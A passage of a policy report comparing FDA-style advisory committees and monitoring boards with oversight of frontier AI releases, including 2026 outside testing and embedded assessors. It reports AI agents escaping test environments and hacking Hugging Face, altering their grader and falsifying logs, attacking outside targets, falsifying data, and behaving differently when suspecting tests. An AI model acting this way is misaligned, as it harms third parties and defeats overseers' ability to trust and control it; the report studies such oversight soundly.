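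Computing power is also an unreliable guide to which models need a licence. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that by late 2023, a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) had outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. A computing threshold that covers only the most dangerous models today may therefore miss equally dangerous ones two years later. If the regulator lowers the threshold to cover them, the number of applications could become unmanageable.

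Law and policy have also changed since some of these proposals were written. When the two American reports appeared in 2024, an executive order by President Biden required developers to report on models above a computing threshold, and both reports used it as a starting point. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union was still finishing its AI Act when Stein and Dunlop wrote. It has since adopted the Act, but the Act does not require a regulator to approve every general-purpose model before release.

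### Whether outside experts can judge the tests

Stein and Dunlop cite research which found that checks by companies or auditors they hire tend to be worse than independent ones. They want the regulator itself to examine the evidence. When uncertain, the regulator would consult a committee of experts and representatives of consumers, industry and the people affected, as the FDA does.

AI Now also sees a use for advisory committees, for example to help an agency write standards or to hear from communities that AI could harm. It considers the FDA's patient representatives the closest medical parallel to involving people on whom companies use AI. *Certified Safe* includes no outside advisers in its summary of the licensing process, in which the company runs the experiments and the regulator judges them.

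FDA advisory committees only give advice, as AI Now correctly notes, but Stein and Dunlop write that in novel, high-stakes cases a committee "decides on approval". They also report that about a quarter of committee members had conflicts of interest in the previous five years and that the FDA regularly waived its rules for them. The article they cite dates from 2008, and waivers later became rare. An AI committee modeled on the FDA's would therefore have less power, and fewer openly conflicted members, than their paper suggests.

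The practical objection is that many people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them, or hope to. The FDA has the same problem. Scott Gottlieb, a former commissioner, joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation. AI Now adds a problem specific to AI. Outside reviewers need a lot of computing power to test a large model, and the main US suppliers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, sell their own AI products.

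Outside judgement still has some value despite these problems. An outside expert may not be able to repeat a company's tests, but can still notice that the company never tested the model with its safeguards removed, or that the company's conclusions go beyond its results. The FDA's advisers do similar work, but the agency's staff check the data first, and a committee for AI would need similar support.

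Both reports also appeared before the FDA stopped holding most of its committee meetings in 2025 and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. replaced all the members of the CDC's vaccine committee. Stein and Dunlop credit changes to the FDA's committees in the 2000s and 2010s with making the agency more independent, but the later events show how quickly an administration can undo such changes. An AI committee could lose its independence just as quickly if one official could dismiss its members.

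### The cost of delay

Some critics say the FDA's caution causes deaths. If the FDA approves a drug that causes heart attacks, the victims can be identified and Congress may hold hearings. If the agency spends an extra year reviewing a drug that would have prevented heart attacks, people die who might have lived, but nobody can identify them. Officials therefore have more reason to fear a bad approval than a needless delay. In an early version of this argument, the economist Sam Peltzman claimed in 1973 that the 1962 law requiring proof of effectiveness had sharply reduced the number of new drugs and left patients worse off overall.

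Opponents of AI licensing apply the same reasoning to software. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, quoted by AI Now, call an FDA for algorithms a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". During each month of review, programmers would be unable to use the security model to repair their software. Rivals abroad might release a similar model in the meantime, and criminals would then have one before the defenders did. *Certified Safe* supports licensing, but it also warns that rules so slow that the United States lost its lead would defeat part of their purpose.

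The direct expense looks less serious. Hinton's billion dollars would have been about ten times the cost of training a leading model in 2024, but spending was growing so fast that *Certified Safe* projected a single training run would cost a billion dollars by 2027. Dunlop told Hendrix that the price of training already keeps most companies out, so strict rules for the few that remain might do little further damage to competition. He added that the European Medicines Agency, Europe's counterpart to the FDA, has an office that helps smaller companies and may charge them lower fees. Delay is harder to make up for with money, because a competitor might release something better during a review as long as the FDA's standard ten months.

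Supporters of licensing can reply that the FDA can recall a bad drug, and doctors can stop prescribing it, but nobody can recall an AI model once people have downloaded copies. Releasing such a model by mistake can't be undone, while an unnecessary delay ends when the review does. The argument is weaker for a model that stays on the developer's own computers, because the developer can switch it off, though perhaps only after someone has misused it. People waiting for a new AI model can also usually keep using the previous one, whereas a patient waiting for a new drug may have no other treatment.

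Nobody has measured either side of this balance for AI, so the fifth premise remains the hardest to settle. Hinton guesses that the situation could become much worse within a year or two, as companies increasingly use AI to improve AI (Ifeng). If he is right, review is urgent, but there may be no time to build an agency like the FDA, which took a century to acquire its present powers. A US agency would also need a clear mandate from Congress, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

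The objection that review causes delay applies mainly to the proposal for a licence. An FDA advisory committee meeting takes about 11 weeks to prepare for, and a company could do much of that work while it was still testing its model. A monitoring board would follow the tests as they happened and need not delay a release unless it found a problem. Someone who believes that the FDA's caution kills patients could therefore oppose a licensing agency for AI and still support either kind of advisory body. A supporter of licensing would answer that a company in a hurry could ignore the advice of either body.

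## What outside reviewers of frontier models can see and do in 2026

The United States does not require a licence to release a frontier model, so outsiders mostly review these models by invitation. The developer chooses which outside organisations (external assessors) may examine its models or safety practices, and agrees with them on what they may look at. None of the assessors described here can stop a release. The European Commission can restrict a model, but only within the European Union.

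### How OpenAI delayed and then released Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because its own tests suggested that the model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's published safety framework, which specifies the safeguards that different capabilities require, sets a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model can reach that level by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and working out how to exploit them without human help. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, the company could not rule this out, and its framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. A White House official said that OpenAI had told the administration about the delay voluntarily.

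OpenAI also had reason for caution because its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an earlier cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it made its training systems more secure.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its new safeguards were good enough for release. Much of the evidence came from OpenAI's own staff. In one test, they told Astra to break into a widely used web browser and supervised it without giving it any ideas. Astra broke into a version that lacked some security protections after 29 hours, and into the official release after another 12 hours.

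OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, explains that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leaders made the decision. Both relied on an internal report on the safeguards, but the public can read only a summary of it.

Outsiders took part as testers:

- Irregular, a security company, set Astra 226 challenges that involved hacking real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.
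- SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra's knowledge of biology and its safeguards. With safeguards on, the model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, simulated difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.
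- Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Four private companies tried to get harmful help from the model despite its safeguards. They found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because the testing period was short and Astra often suspected a test. Its written reasoning showed this suspicion in 41% to 51% of runs, depending on the setting, so it might behave worse when it thinks the task is real.

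The UK institute also had little time and could not complete some of its tests of how well people can monitor Astra. It had a similar problem in April, when it could not verify the final safeguards on another OpenAI model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI might have argued from that evidence alone that Astra fell short of the Critical level. To its credit, the company gave more weight to its own, more alarming results and chose the stricter label. But OpenAI's account of the release decision mentions no recommendation from any outside tester, and the company did not need their agreement.

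Later that month, OpenAI also chose on its own to shelve the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026).

### Why assessors want to work inside the companies

Outside testers have traditionally examined a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because by then the company may have been using the model internally for a long time. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every copy of the model, which a test of the model alone cannot check. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The Hugging Face incident happened during development, so no test of a finished model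 could have caught it.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, took a broader approach and examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They could control what METR disclosed, but METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, they had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

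### Anthropic's terms for METR

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside assessors work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started.

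The METR team at Anthropic has six members. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Unlike a monitoring board, METR's staff can investigate on their own, but Anthropic has already seen, or could see, everything they find.

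METR will publish its own assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic therefore decides what to redact, and METR's recourse is to object publicly, whereas the FDA itself decides whether to accept a drug company's redactions.

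Anthropic says assessors should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Besides METR, it is working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. METR has more access than Anthropic's other assessors and broader rights to publish.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. The blogger SE Gyges rejects that comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), written a month before the detailed terms came out. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, whereas a bank examiner works for a regulator.

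Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

The October terms protect METR's right to publish but do not address Gyges's point about authority. The effect of the social ties is harder to judge, though one test is whether METR criticises the company when it has reason to.

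### METR disagrees with Anthropic in public

On 20 October 2026, five days after Anthropic announced the new terms, METR published a critical review of part of the company's latest risk report. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against human wishes was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but because it thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training than Anthropic did.

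METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

For a review published in May, METR had examined Anthropic's argument about the risks of using AI to automate research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of the confidential material it used:

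- a version of the report that included five passages missing from the public one
- a draft of Anthropic's own internal review of the report
- Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. A company can respond to an assessor's criticism by correcting its argument, much as a sponsor can respond to a monitoring board by changing a trial. But both reviews appeared months after the period they covered. METR was checking whether Anthropic's account of its risks was sound, and Anthropic did not have to wait for METR's conclusion before releasing a model.

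### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman also promised that OpenAI would give outside assessors employee-level access. On 16 November the company named the first four, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Together they will examine OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and how well its models follow human intentions. Each has its own agreement with OpenAI, and two have described theirs.

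Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The team will look at whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it occurs when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

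Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which the research organisation's staff will work at OpenAI's offices and review the company's tests for deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Transluce plans to report to OpenAI and the public. The pilot checks a different part of the evidence from Apollo's work. A good score is weak evidence if the tests cannot detect deception, however carefully the company ran them.

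The four assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. If OpenAI releases the model during a delay, the criticism reaches the public too late to influence that decision. Apollo has the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. For example, if OpenAI denied Apollo's staff access to an important system, Apollo could at least tell readers that the assessment had a gap.

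OpenAI's rules also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which typically make a reviewer wait before taking a job with the company under review. A similar rule might have prevented the dispute over the VIGOR chair's contract with Merck. OpenAI has said it offers to pay its outside testers, that some decline on principle, and that payment never depends on the results. Assessors who accept payment may still worry about getting another contract, as members of monitoring boards may.

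NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme looks much more restrictive than the access Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), although he praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible, but OpenAI does not mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September.

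### A proposal for standard audits

These agreements differ so much that the public may struggle to tell how thorough each review is. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a common scale of four "assurance levels" for audits in which independent auditors use confidential information to check a developer's claims about safety and security. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. The scale would help readers distinguish Apollo's three-day test of Astra from its four months inside OpenAI, but it would not by itself give auditors power over a release.

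### Voluntary review by the US government

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before release. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence, so despite the debate over an FDA for AI, companies still decide whether to release their models. If government testers found a serious danger during that period, they could only warn the company and ask it to wait.

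Officials were still working out the details when OpenAI delayed Astra. Axios reported that some companies had seen a draft process that week. Those companies still did not know how long a review would take, who would see their models or what the government hoped to learn.

### The European Commission's powers

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale in the EU since 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

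Under the Act, the Commission can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. If a separate panel of scientists suspects that a model poses a serious risk, it can alert the Commission. Like an FDA advisory committee, these outsiders advise a public body that can act on their advice. If the evidence is strong enough, the Commission can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

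Developers do not need approval before releasing a model, so the European Commission may not act until people are already using it. A recall would do little about downloaded copies and would not apply outside the EU.

The Commission may soon use its new powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could act against a model on the market but might have little power over accidents like the one at Hugging Face.

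### If a reviewer objects

Suppose METR's team at Anthropic concludes that the company's next model is too dangerous to release. The team can tell Anthropic's managers and publish a warning, with any redactions the company requires, but Anthropic can release the model anyway. The warning might still persuade customers not to use the model or lead the Commission to investigate.

| Reviewer | Who chooses it | What it sees, and when | What it can publish | Whether it can stop a release |
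|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers of Astra | OpenAI, by agreement with each tester | Versions of the model, for a short period before release | OpenAI includes their findings in its system card | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Internal tools and information, on a continuing basis | Its own assessments, with redactions in narrow categories | No |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | Material within an agreed scope, for a limited period | Their own findings, though OpenAI can redact them and ask for a delay | No |
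| US government under the June order | The government, if the developer agrees to take part | The model, for up to 30 days before release | Unclear in August 2026 | No |
| European Commission | EU law | Documents and the model itself, on demand | Its decisions, without companies' confidential information | Yes, within the EU, but developers do not need its approval first |

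## Which features would carry over to AI release decisions

AI developers could copy several features of the two medical bodies almost unchanged. The main exception is the firewall that keeps a trial's results from management. Nobody seems to have put an AI release through either kind of review in full, so the judgements below without a cited source are inferences from how these bodies have worked in medicine.

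### How an AI release differs from a drug trial

Suppose a developer wants to replace its coding agent, a model that writes software and can change files on a user's computer, with a more capable one. Its position differs from that of Green Pharmaceuticals in six ways:

- The developer already holds all the data.
- It usually has no randomised control group, so it may not be able to tell which harms the model caused.
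- Some of the people at risk never agreed to take part. Hugging Face had no role in the test during which OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.
- New models arrive weeks apart. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and shelved its successor later that month.
- If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), it cannot recall the copies.
- The hazard may be the model's ability itself. The skill that lets the agent repair security flaws also lets criminals exploit them.

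These differences matter much more for some features of medical review than for others:

| Feature | Would it carry over? | Main reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter agreed in advance | Yes | Reviewers of any product need settled rules | Inference |
| Thresholds fixed before results | With changes | They work only for harms that reviewers can count or test for | Inference and published proposals |
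| Access to raw data | With changes | The model may be able to alter its own records | Inference |
| Firewall between results and management | No | The developer needs the results to repair the model | Inference |
| Indemnified members | Yes | More people could sue than in a drug trial | Inference and published proposals |
| Conflict screening | With changes | The developer should not pay its own reviewers directly | Published proposals |
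| Public hearing with redaction | With changes | Models change quickly, and details can help attackers | Inference |
| Written reasons for an override | Yes | They cost little and take little time | Inference and published proposals |
| Protected terms of office | With changes | Reviewers need protection from both companies and governments | Inference and published proposals |

### Charters and thresholds

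The developer and its reviewers would have to agree on who sees the results, who receives the recommendation and how to handle a dispute. They could do this more fairly before anyone has committed to a launch date. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 10% for its oversight bodies outside the board of directors. The paper advised the company to clarify whether its many councils oversee decisions or only advise on them.

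The FDA describes monitoring boards that cover a drug's whole development programme. An AI board could likewise follow all of a developer's models, since a board appointed for a single release would barely have met before the next model was ready. For trials whose design may change partway through, the FDA recommends that the board and the sponsor discuss hypothetical results in advance. An AI board could ask what the developer would do if the new agent completed twice as many tasks but also deleted more files.

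A charter could also stop releases from getting too far ahead of review. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that developers publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They accept that no particular ratio between the two is safe. They worry about "review debt", which builds up when a company trains or releases a new model before anyone has properly assessed the problems with the last one. Each developer would state in advance which checks it must finish before the next step. Three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may benefit if companies adopt such ideas.

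Thresholds are harder to transfer, because a developer can set them only for harms it has thought of. In April 2025 OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot too eager to please, a fault researchers call sycophancy. Before the launch, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but its test scores were good and users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI later admitted that launching the update was "the wrong call". The Decoder reports that the company withdrew it after three days.

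OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so it had no threshold that could have stopped the update. Whoever wrote a charter would probably not have predicted the fault either. But the charter could have required a pause whenever several expert testers objected, so that the company did not have to weigh a vague worry against good results just before launch.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends that developers set the criteria before a limited rollout begins. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests predefined stopping criteria for features that directly influence what users do.

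Thresholds for dangerous abilities also need a margin. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government might run its own project to build highly advanced AI. It recommends requiring staff to report a dangerous ability well before it reaches the level at which development must pause. Without that margin, a developer that releases models weeks apart could go from no warning to an emergency between two reviews.

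### Raw data and the firewall

Like a monitoring board, AI reviewers would need the underlying records as well as the developer's summary. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had reached the internet from a test environment and entered real organisations' systems. A reviewer who saw only the test scores could easily have missed these cases.

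Unlike a drug, an AI agent may be able to edit the record of what it did. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their activity logs. Reviewers would therefore need logs that the model could not change. They would also need their own analysts, because a board that meets for a day cannot read 141,000 records. If the developer publishes the weights, even it loses most of the data on how people use the model.

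The firewall is a poor fit for AI releases because the developer already has the results and needs them to repair the model. Green Pharmaceuticals, by contrast, can run its trial without knowing how the groups compare, and its pill stays the same throughout. In May 2026, OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Hiding results from managers could make such delays longer.

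Some secrecy could still help. If the developer compared two versions of a model among its users, it could keep the results from staff whose bonuses depend on the launch. Reviewers could also keep some of their tests from the developer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends that independent bodies hold some test questions under controlled access, because public tests gradually become less informative.

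### Protecting and screening the reviewers

AI reviewers would need indemnification at least as much as members of monitoring boards do. Patients in a trial have signed a consent form that describes its risks, but a hospital that criminals attack with an AI model has signed no such form and might sue everyone who helped get the model released. The damages could also exceed what the developer could pay, and its promise to cover the reviewers would then be worth little.

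Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose "safe harbors" to protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established good practice. Indemnification covers the costs of a lawsuit, whereas a safe harbor can prevent the lawsuit from succeeding. This protection could matter for people who test a model by trying to break its safeguards, since the developer might otherwise sue them.

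The FDA's system of screening advisers and publishing waivers would carry over, but the screening questions would have to change. Reviewers should disclose ties to the developer, its competitors, and the companies that supply its computers. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and auditing, in either direction. They also recommend standard contract terms, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

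Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all participating developers pay into a fund that an independent body manages, so that no company pays its own reviewers. Research on FDA advisers gives this idea some support, because the advisers who tended to favour a company's drug were those with ties only to that company. But reviewers who depend on a common fund might still hesitate to recommend anything that would hurt the whole industry.

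Protected terms would help reviewers who now work under contracts of a few weeks or months. Someone with a three-year term could object to one model and still be there to review the next. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose fixed terms and say the developer should not be able to dismiss the person with authority to stop a release. The health secretary removed all 17 federal vaccine advisers in one day, which shows that a term also has to bind the government if officials make the appointments. A contract with the developer could not bind the government, and the developer might withdraw from it.

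### Public hearings and written reasons

The FDA needs about 11 weeks to prepare an advisory committee meeting, and an AI developer may have replaced the model under discussion by then. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways around its safeguards, while findings about who may approve a release, and who may overrule them, last longest.

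Public hearings would therefore work best on questions that will still matter for later models. For example, a committee could discuss what evidence a developer should provide before releasing any model that can break into well-protected systems. The committee would still sometimes need to examine particular models, because a company can endorse a sensible general rule and then apply it badly.

Redaction would have to cover dangerous technical details as well as trade secrets. The FDA can publish the number of heart attacks in a trial because nobody can use that number to hurt anyone, but a detailed account of how an AI model broke into a web browser could help an attacker do the same. Committee members might therefore have to discuss the most important evidence in a closed session. A public body should decide what to remove, since the developer could otherwise describe embarrassing results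 as dangerous.

Written reasons for an override would be the easiest feature to adopt, and developers could do better here than the FDA, which does not routinely explain why it rejects its advisers' recommendations. AI has a partial precedent in OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. Before publishing their weights in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the models to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Outsiders would have needed a great deal of computing power to repeat this work, so OpenAI asked them to review its methods and results instead.

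METR (2025) made 17 recommendations. The document OpenAI published with the models has one section on the outside recommendations it had implemented and another on those it had not adopted. But METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI was therefore responding to advice on the tests, and had no outside view of the release itself to accept or reject.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a company to record its reasons before it acts and to name anyone who overrides a warning. The timing matters most when a company publishes a model's weights, because it cannot take them back. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge the decision-maker on the evidence available at the time, since holding people responsible for every bad outcome would encourage them to choose whatever is easiest to defend.

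### A staged release with a monitoring board

The developer of the coding agent could create the control group it lacks by giving the new agent to some users and leaving others with the old one. According to *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), software companies already routinely release updates to a small group first. However, research on this method mostly measures how much people use a product or how well the system runs, and little of it covers AI model releases.

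In this invented example, the owners of 200,000 accounts agree to take part, and the developer randomly assigns half of the accounts to the new agent. The board tracks how often the agent deletes or overwrites files without permission, which is a common harm. Over ten days, this happens to about one in 1,000 accounts that use the old agent.

The board's charter provides for five looks at the results, one each time another 50 accounts have lost files. The board uses Pocock's boundary and calculates z as in a drug trial, except that a positive z here means that the new agent is doing more harm:

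| Look | Accounts harmed by the new agent | Accounts harmed by the old agent | z | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (day 2) | 30 | 20 | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| 2 (day 4) | 60 | 40 | 2.00 | 2.41 |
| 3 (day 6) | 91 | 59 | 2.61 | 2.41 |

At the second look, z is above 1.96 but below Pocock's threshold, so the board waits. At the third look, the new agent has harmed 54% more accounts than the old one, and z crosses Pocock's boundary. The board recommends returning everyone to the old agent. Under an O'Brien–Fleming boundary of 2.63, the release would have continued. Pocock's boundary is better here because the board is looking for harm and can stop early with less evidence.

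If the two agents were equally harmful, about one release in 40 would cross the boundary at some point. If the new agent harmed 50% more accounts, the board would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting this by the fifth look.

By day six, the new agent has harmed 32 more accounts than the old one. If the developer had released it to all 10 million users on the first day, the difference would have been about 3,200 accounts.

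The board still only gives advice, but a developer can program a rollout to reverse itself when z crosses the boundary, unless a named manager overrides the reversal and publishes the reasons. The company would keep the final decision, but it would have to act to continue the release, rather than just ignore a letter from the board. The board should also see how much useful work each agent does, just as a DSMB sees a drug's benefits as well as its harms.

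The board counts accounts rather than incidents because one careless instruction might cause the same user to lose files five times. Kaur describes a similar problem in safety tests that contain many versions of the same question. If the questions come in groups of ten and the answers within each group are only slightly correlated (0.1), a test with 520 questions provides about as much information as one with 274 unrelated questions.

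Users may also take days to notice a missing file. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) points out that a new version can change when an event occurs as well as whether it occurs. A faster agent might look worse at first only because its mistakes are discovered sooner. The paper's statistical method accounts for such delays and lets a company check results continuously without the extra false alarms that repeated checks normally cause.

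*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers trials that randomly give people access to AI and measure how it affects them. According to the paper, such a trial can go wrong if the control group uses AI without permission or the developer updates the model partway through. The coding agent's developer should therefore freeze both versions until the comparison ends. The guidelines also set a stricter significance level, 0.5%, for new claims about what AI causes. A z of 2.61 corresponds to about 0.9% and would miss that level, but a board can reasonably act on weaker evidence to protect users.

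### What counting cannot rule out

Now suppose the board also watches for a catastrophe, such as the agent helping someone to shut down a hospital, and sees none. If the true chance of a catastrophe is p for each use, and the uses are independent, the probability of seeing none in n uses is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n uses without an event, they can be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 3/n, but they cannot rule out a rate just below that.

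Kaur applies the rule to AI safety tests, including a widely used set of 520 harmful requests called AdvBench. The first two limits in this table are Kaur's, and the others follow from the same rule:

| Uses without an event | Highest rate still plausible | Events at that rate in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 1 in 174 | About 57,000 |
| 2,100 | 1 in 701 | About 14,000 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 33,000 | About 300 |
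| 30 million | About 1 in 10 million | About 1 |

In the staged release, 100,000 accounts use the new agent. Even if none of them is involved in a catastrophe, the results are compatible with about 300 catastrophes among the developer's 10 million users over a similar period. To reduce that figure to one, the developer would need 30 million accounts without a catastrophe, three times as many as it has. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) similarly warns that heavy use can turn unlikely events into eventual certainties.

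Even 30 million clean uses would be reassuring only if later users behaved like the earlier ones. The volunteers in a staged release are mostly programmers doing ordinary work, and a criminal group might wait until everyone can use the agent. A drug trial that excludes the sickest patients has a similar weakness, but it doesn't face an adversary who can wait for the trial to end. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) adds that a clean record can put an upper limit on the risk only when combined with a model of how much harm failures cause.

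Counting harmful answers works when they are common. Kaur calculates that if a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of requests, a test with 299 requests has less than a 5% chance of missing the problem. If the harmful answer occurs once in 10,000 requests, the test would need almost 30,000 requests to have the same chance of catching it.

For rare catastrophes, reviewers can learn more by testing whether the model has the dangerous ability at all. One success shows that it does. A failure is harder to interpret because the testers may not have tried hard enough. Kaur therefore recommends first using the same method on a model known to have the ability. Suppose that expert testers succeed 90% of the time with such a model, and that the method gives a false alarm 10% of the time with a harmless one. A failed attempt then cuts the odds that the new model has the ability by a factor of nine. In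 a test for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 requests, it would take about 4,400 harmless answers to provide as much evidence.

Kaur chose those success rates to illustrate the method, and no real test is known to achieve them. Each attempt here is a whole campaign by the testers, however many requests they send. The evidence is also weaker if the model performs below its ability when its input looks like a test, as some models can.

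A randomised trial can measure the danger more directly. Researchers could give an AI model to half of a group of beginners and see whether it helps them complete a harmless task that requires the same skills as an attack. This would show how much the model adds to what people can already do, but it could take longer than the few weeks between releases. Reviewers would still have to rely on their own judgement, rather than a stopping boundary, to decide whether the developer's safeguards would stop a determined attacker.

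### A board or a committee for each decision

A confidential board and a public committee would be useful at different points in a model's release:

| Decision | Confidential board | Public committee | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use inside the company | Can examine an unreleased model and the company's security | Would expose secrets, but can debate general rules beforehand | Board |
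| Limited release | Can compare the old and new models as results arrive | Meets too rarely to follow the results | Board |
| General release on the developer's computers | Can keep watching and recommend withdrawal | Can debate which risks the public should accept | Both |
| General release of the weights | Can review the tests, but cannot help to recall the model | Can question the developer while it can still change its mind | Committee, advised by the board |

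A review that begins with the public release would come too late to prevent accidents like the one at Hugging Face. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that each company create an independent board, possibly made up of outside experts, to make the final decision on using a model internally. This board would have more power than a DSMB, although the company would still appoint it. A public committee would be a poor choice for this decision, because competitors and hackers would learn from its hearing about a model the company had not yet secured for release.

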